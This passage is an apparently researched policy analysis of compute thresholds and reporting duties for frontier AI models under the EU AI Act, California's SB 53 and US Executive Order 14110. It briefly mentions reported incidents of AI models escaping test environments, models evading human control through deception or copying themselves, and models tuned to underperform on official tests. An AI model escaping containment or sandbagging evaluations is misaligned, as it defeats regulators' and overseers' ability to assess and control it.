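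The argument that internal use can still count comes from Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act. It exempts a company from the duties when it uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. If an unreleased model wrote much of the code for a company's commercial chatbot, the company could struggle to argue that this work was not essential to the product. The recital also treats a model as on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which under the Act can include the provider's own use in the EU.

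On the opposing reading, a recital can help interpret the Act's articles but cannot create a duty they do not contain. The articles impose duties on companies that place models on the EU market, and they exclude research and development before that point. A company that uses an unreleased model to design its successor can describe this as research and add that its engineers do the work in California, so nothing has entered service in the EU.

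The contrary reading seems stronger for a model that staff only test or use in experiments than for one used daily to work on products sold to Europeans, because the recital's conditions would have little purpose if every internal use were exempt.

In California, a company can become a frontier developer without releasing anything, but it owes a transparency report only when it deploys a frontier model. Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of frontier models, so officials could learn something about an unreleased model. Like the other duties, this one applies only to models above the compute threshold. Anthropic's statement about compute covered the models it had released, and if its three internal models used less than 10^26 operations, SB 53 would not require it to tell the state about them.

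Executive Order 14110 avoided the problem because its duties did not depend on release. California may move in that direction. In November 2026, after dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments, the state recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

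### Whether to move the EU threshold

France asked the European Commission in January 2025 to update the 10^25 threshold before the duties began that August. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reports that the request, made in a paper on simplifying EU rules, also covered the other criteria for classifying a model as a systemic risk. The article mentions no proposed figure. France had a commercial interest in the outcome because its economy ministry was promoting start-ups such as Mistral, whose models were only slightly above the threshold.

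Under Article 51, the Commission can raise or lower the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within a set period, normally three months. The Commission must change the threshold when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

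The threshold had not changed by the end of August 2025. Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026, tens of models looked likely to cross it within months. He described the issue as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market and stay predictable for companies.

Supporters of a higher threshold can point out that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. GPT-4 used about twice the threshold in 2023, and Grok-3 used about 46 times the threshold in 2025. A company whose model exceeds the threshold but is far behind the leaders must now either accept the stricter duties or persuade the Commission that they shouldn't apply, and an evaluation unit of 36 people has to deal with the extra cases. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove 23 of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list that have a numerical estimate.

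Kaplan's disclosure makes raising the EU threshold much less attractive. At 10^26, the EU's presumption would no longer cover most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were at the frontier. An increase large enough to exclude models behind the frontier could also exclude some at the frontier, because compute no longer separates the two groups well.

A provider caught by a low threshold can argue for an exemption, but with a high threshold the Commission has to find the missed model and prove the case itself. The low threshold is therefore safer for a small office with little information, although it creates unnecessary paperwork for companies.

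Capability tests would match the Act's legal standard more closely than compute does, because the standard is high-impact capabilities and compute is only grounds for presuming them. But the tests come too late to govern training, and their scores depend on how long the model is allowed to reason and which tools it has. A developer could also tune a model to do badly on the official tests to avoid the stricter tier.

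California faces the same trade-off in its yearly review of SB 53's definitions. The criteria in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* favour measures that are simple as well as verifiable and available early. Compute is simple and available early but hard to verify, while outsiders can repeat capability tests once they have access to the model.

Another candidate measure is pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based partly on it. Loss measures the result of training instead of the resources used, so developers could not avoid the limits by training more efficiently. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool, but objects that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game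 and would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. Both were discussing limits that companies would set for themselves, but Kaplan's objections would also apply to a legal threshold.

This evidence supports keeping the 10^25 threshold as a first filter and adding capability tests more than it supports simply raising the threshold. The compute threshold gives early warning, and the tests could then remove weak models from the stricter tier and add strong models that fall below the threshold. The Act already allows both adjustments.

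### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model that used less than 10^25 FLOP if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The provider must then meet the stricter duties, but can ask for a reassessment after six months.

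Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission should consider, including the model's size, data and training compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its test results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there.

The Commission's case for covering DeepSeek-V3, for example, would rest mainly on test results close to those of GPT-4o, a model the presumption covered. DeepSeek-V3's reach would be harder to establish, because companies can download an open model and run it on their own computers without registering with anyone. The Commission would probably need its own evaluations, or the provider's cooperation, to build the rest of the case.

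There is no public record of the Commission designating any model below the threshold. Its enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so the lack of designations is weak evidence about whether it will use this power. California officials have no equivalent power. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations stays outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, however capable it is, unless the Legislature changes the law.

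## Reporting to the US Commerce Department under Executive Order 14110

The United States was the first to put a compute-triggered duty into practice. In January 2024, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning very large AI models. It later proposed quarterly reports, but President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 before they began. There is no public list of the companies that answered the survey, and officials have described the answers only in general terms.

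### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting information about "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained, widely applicable models with at least tens of billions of parameters. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

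Nobody can tell whether a model fits that description without testing it, so the order relied on its compute thresholds (10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data) until the Secretary set other technical conditions. A company developing such a model, or showing an intent to develop one, had to report:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
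- who owned and held the model's weights, and how it secured them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make it safer

The order called for red-team tests to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's technical standards agency. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself.

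The order required companies to share the results of any safety tests they ran, but did not require them to run any. Section 4.2 also gave Commerce no power to delay or block a model's release. Officials sometimes described the reporting requirement as a duty to test. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, told the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast that the order made sure companies were "actually doing the safety tests".

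The separate duty to report large computing clusters applied to anyone who acquired, developed or possessed one, even if they trained no models. The order also required Commerce to propose rules making American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on the companies' chips. Commerce had proposed a draft by 29 January 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

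### The Defense Production Act

Congress had not passed a law requiring AI developers to report to the government, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law best known for letting the government have its purchases filled before a supplier's other orders. The law firm Covington pointed out in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that the Act also lets the government collect information about the defence industry, although the order did not specify which of the Act's powers it was using.

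Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which ran the collection, later cited section 705 of the Defense Production Act as its authority. The section lets the President obtain information and require reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" where necessary to administer the Act. This power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

Critics objected that the government was using a wartime supply law beyond its purpose to regulate AI. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), which campaigns for limited government, called the reporting rule an abuse of the Act and asked BIS to withdraw it. Senator Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the reporting obligations were "expansive, invasive, and novel requirements that Congress never expressly enacted into law".

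BIS wrote in the Federal Register that manufacturers of military aircraft, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that more capable models would make their products more effective. It said the government therefore needed to know how many American companies could build such models and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defence work. The government also needed to prepare for adversaries using such models to develop weapons. In BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, described the reports as an extension of its long history of industry surveys.

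The wording of the Act strongly supports the reply, because it covers both one-off surveys and regular reports and defines national defence broadly enough to include critical infrastructure and homeland security. The reply is weaker on Cruz's point about Congress, because giving the government a general power to study the defence industry is quite different from deciding that AI companies should report their safety tests. No court ruled on the question. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded from the public comments that a court challenge was unlikely and that the reporting requirements would last unless the next administration scrapped them.

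The choice of law also determined who would see the reports. Section 705 prohibits the government from disclosing what it collects unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defence. Buchanan said the government lacked the authority to make companies publish details such as the sources of their training data, and that only Congress could grant it.

### The January 2024 survey

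BIS issued its mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline. On 29 January, the White House announced that agencies had used the Defense Production Act "to compel" the leading developers to report to Commerce, especially about their safety tests.

The announcement is better evidence that companies had received a legal demand for the results than that the government already had them, because the survey had gone out on the Friday and the announcement came on the Monday. In the next sentence, the White House said that companies "now must share" the information. The law firm Mayer Brown also inferred, in *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024), that the White House was referring to the survey.

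In October 2024, the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) gave clearer evidence that companies had answered. It stated that companies "have notified" the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters.

It is unclear whether BIS sent a second survey. In June 2024, Buchanan said officials would base their questions to companies on testing guidance due that July from the AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST. The order required information "on an ongoing basis", but BIS has described only one survey, the one from January, which it called a "pilot" when it proposed its rule in September.

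The maximum penalty for wilfully failing to answer the survey was a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports*. The fine is trivial compared with the $69 million that Clark estimates a 10^26 training run would cost, but the prison term might have been a stronger deterrent for executives.

### The proposed quarterly reports

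On 11 September 2024, BIS published its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, which also covered computing clusters. The proposal kept the main threshold but changed some other conditions.

| | Executive order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
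| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Speed of a computing cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Network linking the cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of the cluster | A single data centre | No single-site condition |
| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, looking six months ahead |

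Requiring a faster network would have excluded some clusters, but dropping the single-site condition could have added others, such as chips in neighbouring buildings with a fast enough connection between them.

The rule would have covered American companies and citizens, including companies' foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. It would have worked as follows:

1. By 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October each year, a company would email BIS if it was training a model above the threshold or acquiring a large enough cluster, or planned to within six months.
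2. BIS would send questions about training plans, weight security, red-team results and other safety matters, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. It would have seven days to answer any follow-up questions.
4. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this every quarter, and could stop after seven such confirmations in a row.

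BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about two and a half full-time employees.

Under this schedule, BIS could have received safety results after a model's release. If a company tested a model in late July and released it on 1 August, the next filing date would be 15 October. The company would then have 30 days to answer the questions that followed, so BIS might not see the results until mid-November. BIS could have learned of the training plan much earlier and might have asked for the results sooner, but the rule did not require a report before release. Buchanan had said in June that companies would hand over their safety information before releasing their systems.

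### Public comments

Industry groups focused on the reporting burden. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, wanted reports to be annual instead of quarterly. Its members thought BIS had underestimated the work, because each report would need input from teams responsible for computing, model development, testing, sales forecasts and legal advice. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, was also concerned about quarterly reporting.

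The Chamber divided 5,000 hours by 15 companies and concluded that BIS was allowing a maximum of 333 hours per company. That figure is the minimum average, because BIS expected at most 15 companies. With five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours.

Either way, the cost was small for these companies. At $500 an hour, 5,000 hours across the whole industry would cost $2.5 million, less than 4% of Clark's estimate for one 10^26 training run. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, also argued in *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* that compliance would cost little relative to training a large model or running a cluster. The group accepted compute as an interim threshold.

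The industry's worries about secrecy were more serious, because the reports would reveal what the leading developers planned to train and how they guarded their weights. That information would be valuable to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. BIS had proposed collecting the initial notices by email. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, asked BIS to use a more secure method and to collect only the data it needed. CCIA and the Chamber wanted an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests. CCIA and SIIA also wanted a consistent method of counting compute.

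The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, asked BIS to adjust the reporting requirements for open-source models so that the rule would not put their developers at a disadvantage (Omaar, 2024, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*).

Safety groups wanted BIS to hear from people other than the companies. In *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, proposed a confidential channel for employees to report risks their employer had missed or hidden. It also wanted a register of large collections of advanced chips. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* suggested a voluntary channel for staff and outside parties. A chip register could have helped BIS find companies that failed to report, and staff could have told it about errors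 in the reports it received.

Encode, an advocacy group, thought that quarterly reports were generally adequate but that BIS might sometimes need one sooner. It cited press reports that a leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a model before release. After further review, the team judged the model unsafe, although employees disagreed about the reason.

In its *Response to Bureau of Industry and Security proposed reporting requirements* (2024), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, asked BIS to refer to NIST's draft guidance on preventing misuse. The order had linked red-team reports to NIST guidance, but the proposed rule's text omitted the link. Without a common method, one company might find low risk using much easier tests than another's, and BIS would struggle to compare their findings.

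### Who reported and what officials learned

The government has not publicly named the companies that answered the survey. *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes them only as "major AI developers and compute providers." OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta are obvious candidates because each had a model on Epoch AI's list of those above 10^25 FLOP, but this does not show that any of them received or answered the survey. The voluntary safety commitments that 15 companies had made to the White House do not show this either. BIS's upper estimate of the number of companies above the compute thresholds was also 15, but the two groups may not have been the same.

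Officials have said even less about the contents of the answers. Commerce listed the types of information it had received, but gave no totals and described no dangerous ability or security weakness that the survey had revealed. It also did not identify any decision that had changed because of the answers.

BIS's proposal gives little sign that the agency had nonpublic information. More than seven months after issuing the survey, BIS still estimated that "between zero and 15" companies were above the thresholds. It cited a public article by Epoch AI to support its statement that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The public record therefore offers almost no evidence of what the survey achieved. This doesn't show that the survey failed, since BIS may have known more than it could legally publish.

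It is also unclear which models the reported red-team results came from, if almost no model in use exceeded 10^26 operations. BIS may have asked about models below the threshold, since it sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models, or a company may already have had an unreleased model above the threshold. The first explanation is more likely, because Epoch AI's list contains no model from 2023 or 2024 with an estimate above 10^26. BIS has not published the survey questions, which would settle the matter.

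### Whether a model crossed 10^26 before the revocation

No model released while the order was in force is known to have used more than 10^26 operations. However, xAI's Grok-3 had probably passed that threshold in training before the order was revoked, since it was released in February 2025 and used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations.

By a rough calculation, Grok-3 would have needed about 135 days of training on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 40% utilisation, and would have crossed the threshold around day 30, with 105 days left. Even if training had continued until the last day of February 2025, it would have crossed the threshold in mid-November 2024. With twice as many chips, it would have crossed in early January 2025, still before the order was revoked on 20 January.

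The size and speed of the cluster are assumptions, and xAI has not confirmed the compute estimate. But the estimate is so far above 10^26 operations that training likely passed that threshold before 20 January. The order applied to companies that intended to develop models above the threshold, so xAI's duty to report would have started before training did.

It is unknown whether xAI told Commerce about the model. If xAI answered the January 2024 survey and already had plans for a model of this size, BIS could have learned of them a year before the release. If xAI made those plans later, BIS might have heard nothing, because the quarterly reports that would have covered them had not begun.

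### The voluntary testing agreements of August 2024

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the AI Safety Institute to let government experts examine their systems before release. These agreements were separate from the mandatory reports, though both involved the Commerce Department and safety tests. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of an event that December, Buchanan described the institute's relationship with companies as "100 percent voluntary". The institute had already examined an OpenAI system that was released a few days before the event.

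The agreements gave officials access to the model itself, which section 4.2 did not. The institute's staff could run their own tests, whereas a BIS survey produced a company's written account of its tests. Companies also had a reason to cooperate because, according to Buchanan, their employees said they lacked expertise in areas such as the overlap between AI and biology, where the government had decades of experience.

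The weakness of the institute's agreements was that a company could refuse them. Section 4.2 covered every developer above the threshold, while the institute had agreements with only two. The government's pre-release tests in late 2024 are therefore evidence of what those two companies would accept, not evidence that the reporting duty worked.

The two programmes had one connection. Buchanan expected the institute's guidance to shape the questions BIS asked companies, and thought this would lead companies to change their procedures before they were asked. That is plausible, but neither he nor Commerce has identified a company that did so.

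### Revocation and what remained

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He issued a new order three days later. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 had required only reporting, though Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described the new order as effectively ending safety testing requirements.

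The quarterly reports never began. Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, 101 days before the revocation. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. There is no sign that BIS finalised it afterwards. It is unclear whether BIS formally withdrew it, but the revocation ended the order's requirement that BIS collect the information.

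The legal power to require these reports did not end with Executive Order 14110, because it came from section 705, part of an Act of Congress, which an older order, Executive Order 13603, had already authorized BIS to use. BIS had also planned to run the AI survey under an existing approval for industry surveys. A later administration could therefore try to send AI developers another mandatory survey without a new law, as long as the Act remained in force. There is no public evidence that BIS has done so since January 2025, or that companies have kept sending it reports.

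Voluntary testing continued, and in May 2026 Commerce announced new agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued later that year, expanded national security oversight of the most advanced models, but the Congressional Research Service describes that oversight as voluntary too. Neither measure restored the requirement to tell Commerce about planned training runs.

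## Notifying the European Commission of a systemic-risk model

Since 2 August 2025, the EU has relied on companies to notify the European Commission themselves, whereas the Commerce Department sent its survey to companies it had identified. The Commission has confirmed receiving information from providers in the first year, but its public statements do not name any provider that notified it, or any model. Its pages on the notification rules also do not include the public list of systemic-risk models that the Act requires.

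### When the two-week clock starts

Article 51 presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning those of the most advanced models. Article 52 requires the model's provider to notify the European Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets that requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met".

The notification period can start before training does, because the European Commission expects providers to act on their advance estimate of training compute. The first three cases below are hypothetical, and the last comes from the Commission's instructions for the day the duties began.

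| What happens | Clock starts | Notify by |
|---|---|---|
| On 10 September, engineers estimate that a run starting on 1 October will use 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 10 September | 24 September, a week before training starts |
| A company first estimated 9.0 × 10^24; on 3 March it approves extra reinforcement learning that will bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25 | 3 March | 17 March, even if the model is already on sale |
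| A company does not track its compute, and the total passes 10^25 on 20 March | 20 March | 3 April, even if nobody at the company has noticed |
| On 2 August 2025, a company has trained, is training or is planning a model above the threshold, for release after that date | 2 August 2025 | 16 August 2025 |

The Commission interprets the trigger for early notice slightly more broadly than the Act's wording. Under Article 52, the trigger is knowing that a model will meet the requirement. Under the guidelines, a provider should give notice once it can reasonably foresee that this is "reasonably likely". A company whose training plan depended on a funding round could argue that it did not yet know. The guidelines are not binding, so a court might accept that argument, but a company that waited would be taking a risk to avoid a short filing.

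Article 52 bases the duty to notify on high-impact capabilities rather than compute. Read literally, it would also cover a provider that matched the most advanced models with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. However, the European Commission says in its answers to common questions that it does not expect providers of models below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or meet the safety duties unless it has designated their model.

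This reading gives companies certainty, because they can calculate their own compute more easily than they can rank an unfinished model against its competitors. But it means nobody has to notify the Commission of a highly capable model that stays under the threshold, as DeepSeek-V3 did.

### What a notification contains

A provider that accepts the classification has little to send beyond its compute estimate and the method behind it. The guidelines do not mention test results or safeguards for an uncontested notification, since these belong in the safety documents the provider sends separately. The AI Office therefore learns that there is a model to supervise, but very little about how dangerous it might be.

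Providers file notifications through EU SEND, an online platform for sending confidential documents to the Commission. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they must use the same platform for incident reports, safety frameworks and model reports. The Act requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market, although free and open-source models without systemic risk can be exempt. The representative can file the notification for the provider.

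An earlier version of that page told providers to email the AI Office. It survives on a Sorbonne University website as SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Industry groups had criticised a similar arrangement in the American proposal as insecure. It is unclear whether any provider emailed its compute figures to the EU before the Commission introduced the platform.

### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

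A provider can contest the classification when it notifies. Article 52 allows this only "exceptionally", and the provider has to supply the evidence.

The more promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities despite its compute. The provider should submit benchmark results, or a forecast of them if training is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe anything else that affects what the model can do, such as its design, size, training data, training methods, input length and expected use of tools. A contested notification can therefore contain far more than an uncontested one. The Commission will accept the argument if the evidence is well substantiated and "manifestly" calls the presumption into question.

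The standard changes as models improve, because the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. Suppose a company notifies the Commission of a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok-3 used about 30 times as much in early 2025, so the compute figure would favour the company. Low benchmark scores would help it more. But if the company advertised the model as equal to the best available, it would have trouble persuading the Commission that the model is well behind them.

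A provider can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". The guidelines give no example of such a model, and providers cannot rely on safeguards, including planned ones. That leaves providers few arguments, and it is unclear whether limiting a model to a few customers would count as a characteristic of the model or as a safeguard.

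Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. The final decision must include reasons. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for that decision, and contesting the classification does not suspend the provider's duties in the meantime.

Suppose the company in the table's first row notifies on 24 September and contests the classification. Its model passes 10^25 FLOP on 20 October, and the Commission decides on 15 January. The systemic-risk duties apply from 20 October whatever the Commission decides. If it rejects the company's arguments, the duties continue. If it accepts them, the duties end on the day the company learns of the decision, after applying for 12 weeks. A company therefore cannot delay its safety work by raising a weak objection, and even one with a strong case may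 have to do much of that work before the Commission agrees that it was unnecessary.

A provider that notifies before training has only forecasts, so the Commission may consider test results when they become available. It can also accept the provider's arguments for an exemption but set conditions for reassessing the model. An exempted provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, or if it learns that the decision was based on seriously incomplete or incorrect information. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

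A model's relative standing usually falls with time, but Article 52 does not clearly let a provider leave the tier for that reason. Providers can request a reassessment after six months if the Commission designated their models using the criteria in Annex XIII, but the article does not extend this right to those that entered the tier through the compute threshold. The Commission's willingness to consider new information might help them, but the guidelines assess a model's relative standing as of the date of notification. Without a clearer rule, the tier could fill with models that were at the frontier when their providers notified the Commission but no longer are.

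If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, so the provider gains no legal advantage by staying silent. The Commission also has a separate power to designate a model for its capabilities or impact, in which case the duties start only when the provider learns of the decision.

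In the first year, the Commission could accept arguments and designate models but could not yet impose fines. A provider that missed the notification deadline that year risked designation and a poor start with its future regulator, but no immediate penalty.

### Models on the market before 2 August 2025

The August 2027 deadline for models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 matters more because the Commission defines "model" broadly. It treats every version a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the provider sells a later version under a new name.

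Suppose a company releases a model in June 2025. A year later, it trains the same base model further with extensive reinforcement learning and launches the result as its new flagship. On the Commission's reading, the new release is still the June 2025 model, so the company has until August 2027 to comply. If the company had pre-trained a new base model instead, it would have had to notify the Commission before the training run began.

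The European Commission defends this definition as a source of legal certainty, because developers make many small changes after release and nobody has found a good boundary between an update and a new model. It acknowledges that the longer deadline may cover a release happening now, and that telling whether a release is a new model may require non-public technical details. The definition works well for routine updates, but less well when most of a product's new abilities come from training after the base model is finished, because the old model's deadline could then cover the most important new version.

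The Commission also made allowances for companies that were preparing new models when the duties began. It asked companies that expected difficulties to explain how and when they would comply, and promised particular consideration for those that had never placed a systemic-risk model on the EU market. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office would treat signatories of the Code of Practice as acting in good faith if they did not fully implement every commitment in the first year. These allowances did not postpone the notification deadline.

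### Who has notified

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* is the most direct official account of the first year. It confirms that the AI Office had received information from providers since 2025 and had held "technical compliance dialogues" with them to improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks. It also says that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code of Practice and were implementing it. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* covered the remarks about the dialogues before enforcement began, so the dialogues they describe took place when the Commission could not yet compel anyone to answer.

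The statement is good evidence that the AI Office was in contact with providers. It is weaker evidence that providers notified on time, because it mentions the duty to notify but not the number of notifications received. It also does not give the number of dialogues or an example of a practice that improved because of one.

*EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) had given a less favourable account in March 2026. It reported an official's view that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming. The larger providers' hesitation extended to a mandatory summary of their training data. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can attend meetings and still hold back documents. But larger providers are the most likely to exceed 10^25 FLOP, so the official's complaint concerned the group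 for which notification matters most.

By late August 2026, the AI Office had a working idea of which companies provided systemic-risk models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent these providers additional questions about the systemic-risk duties. Officials could have identified the companies from their notifications, the dialogues or public estimates. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not specify which companies had received the requests.

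The strongest indirect evidence about a named company is a Euractiv report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act of a hack involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, so the incident report suggests that OpenAI accepted that at least one of its models was in that tier. It does not establish when OpenAI notified the Commission of that model.

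Other evidence comes from the training-data summaries, which providers must publish for all general-purpose models, including those trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. AIAL, a research group in Ireland, searched for these summaries when enforcement began. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) excludes models with the 2027 deadline from the count of missing summaries. A published summary shows that a company is responding to the Act, but not that it considers its model a systemic risk.

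| Company | What is publicly known | What it suggests about notification |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reported an incident under the Act; published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol | Probably accepts that it has a systemic-risk model; the model and date of notification are unknown |
| Anthropic and Google | Published training-data summaries | They engage with the Act; no confirmed notification |
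| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and came out in July 2024 | Deadline for that model is August 2027 |
| xAI | Grok-3 came out in February 2025; xAI has published a summary for Grok | Deadline for Grok-3 is August 2027 if it was on the EU market by August 2025; no confirmed notification of a later model |
| Mistral | Its two models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list were only slightly above or near the threshold; it has published summaries | The 2027 deadline covers models already on the EU market; no confirmed notification of a later one |
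| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP; AIAL found no summary for its recent models | The Commission would not expect a notification for V3; the position of later models is unknown |
| MiniMax | The only Chinese provider for which AIAL found a summary | It engages with the Act; no confirmed notification |
| Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Moonshot, Tencent and Xiaomi | AIAL found no summaries | Unknown, partly because some of their models may be below the threshold |

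Press lists of companies that the rules would cover do not show which companies notified the Commission. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), for instance, named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral two weeks before the duties began.

The missing summaries from Chinese providers deserve the most attention. A company based outside the EU has the same duties once it places a model on the EU market, and releasing a model for free download can count as doing so. AIAL notes that observers had compared the abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with those of the larger American models. If a company has not published a summary, outsiders have little reason to assume that it has sent the Commission a confidential notification. However, the missing summaries do not prove that any of these companies broke the notification rule.

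The Commission has not announced a late notification, a contested classification or a designation of a model whose provider failed to notify the Commission, though any of these could have happened without the public knowing. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal Commission document had given lower priority to new rules on the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. The Commission could still designate models under the Act's existing criteria, but the lower priority suggests that it did not expect to use that power often that year.

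### The missing list and the case for secrecy

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and to keep it up to date. The article sets no date for the first version and makes publication subject to the protection of intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. Neither the Commission's explanation of the notification system nor its page with the text of Article 52 contains or links to a list.

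There is a good case for keeping the notifications themselves confidential. A company may have to notify before training starts, so its notification can reveal its plans for a new model and the size of the training run. Competitors could use this to estimate the company's budget and release schedule. A company that contests the classification may also send details of the model's design and training methods. If companies expected this material to become public, they might share less in the compliance dialogues, and the AI Office depended on their cooperation in the first year.

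These reasons do not justify withholding the name of a model that is already on sale. Listing it would reveal only that it is in the stricter tier, usually because its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Training compute above that threshold varies so widely that a competitor would learn almost nothing about the model's cost or design. The trade-secret exception could, however, justify leaving an unreleased model off the list until its launch.

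The lack of a list also makes it harder for companies that modify other companies' models to know whether they become providers. If such a company does not know the original model's training compute, the cutoff for becoming a provider depends on whether the original is a systemic-risk model. A company that guesses wrong could use a cutoff a hundred times too high or too low. It can ask the original provider, but a public list would remove the uncertainty.

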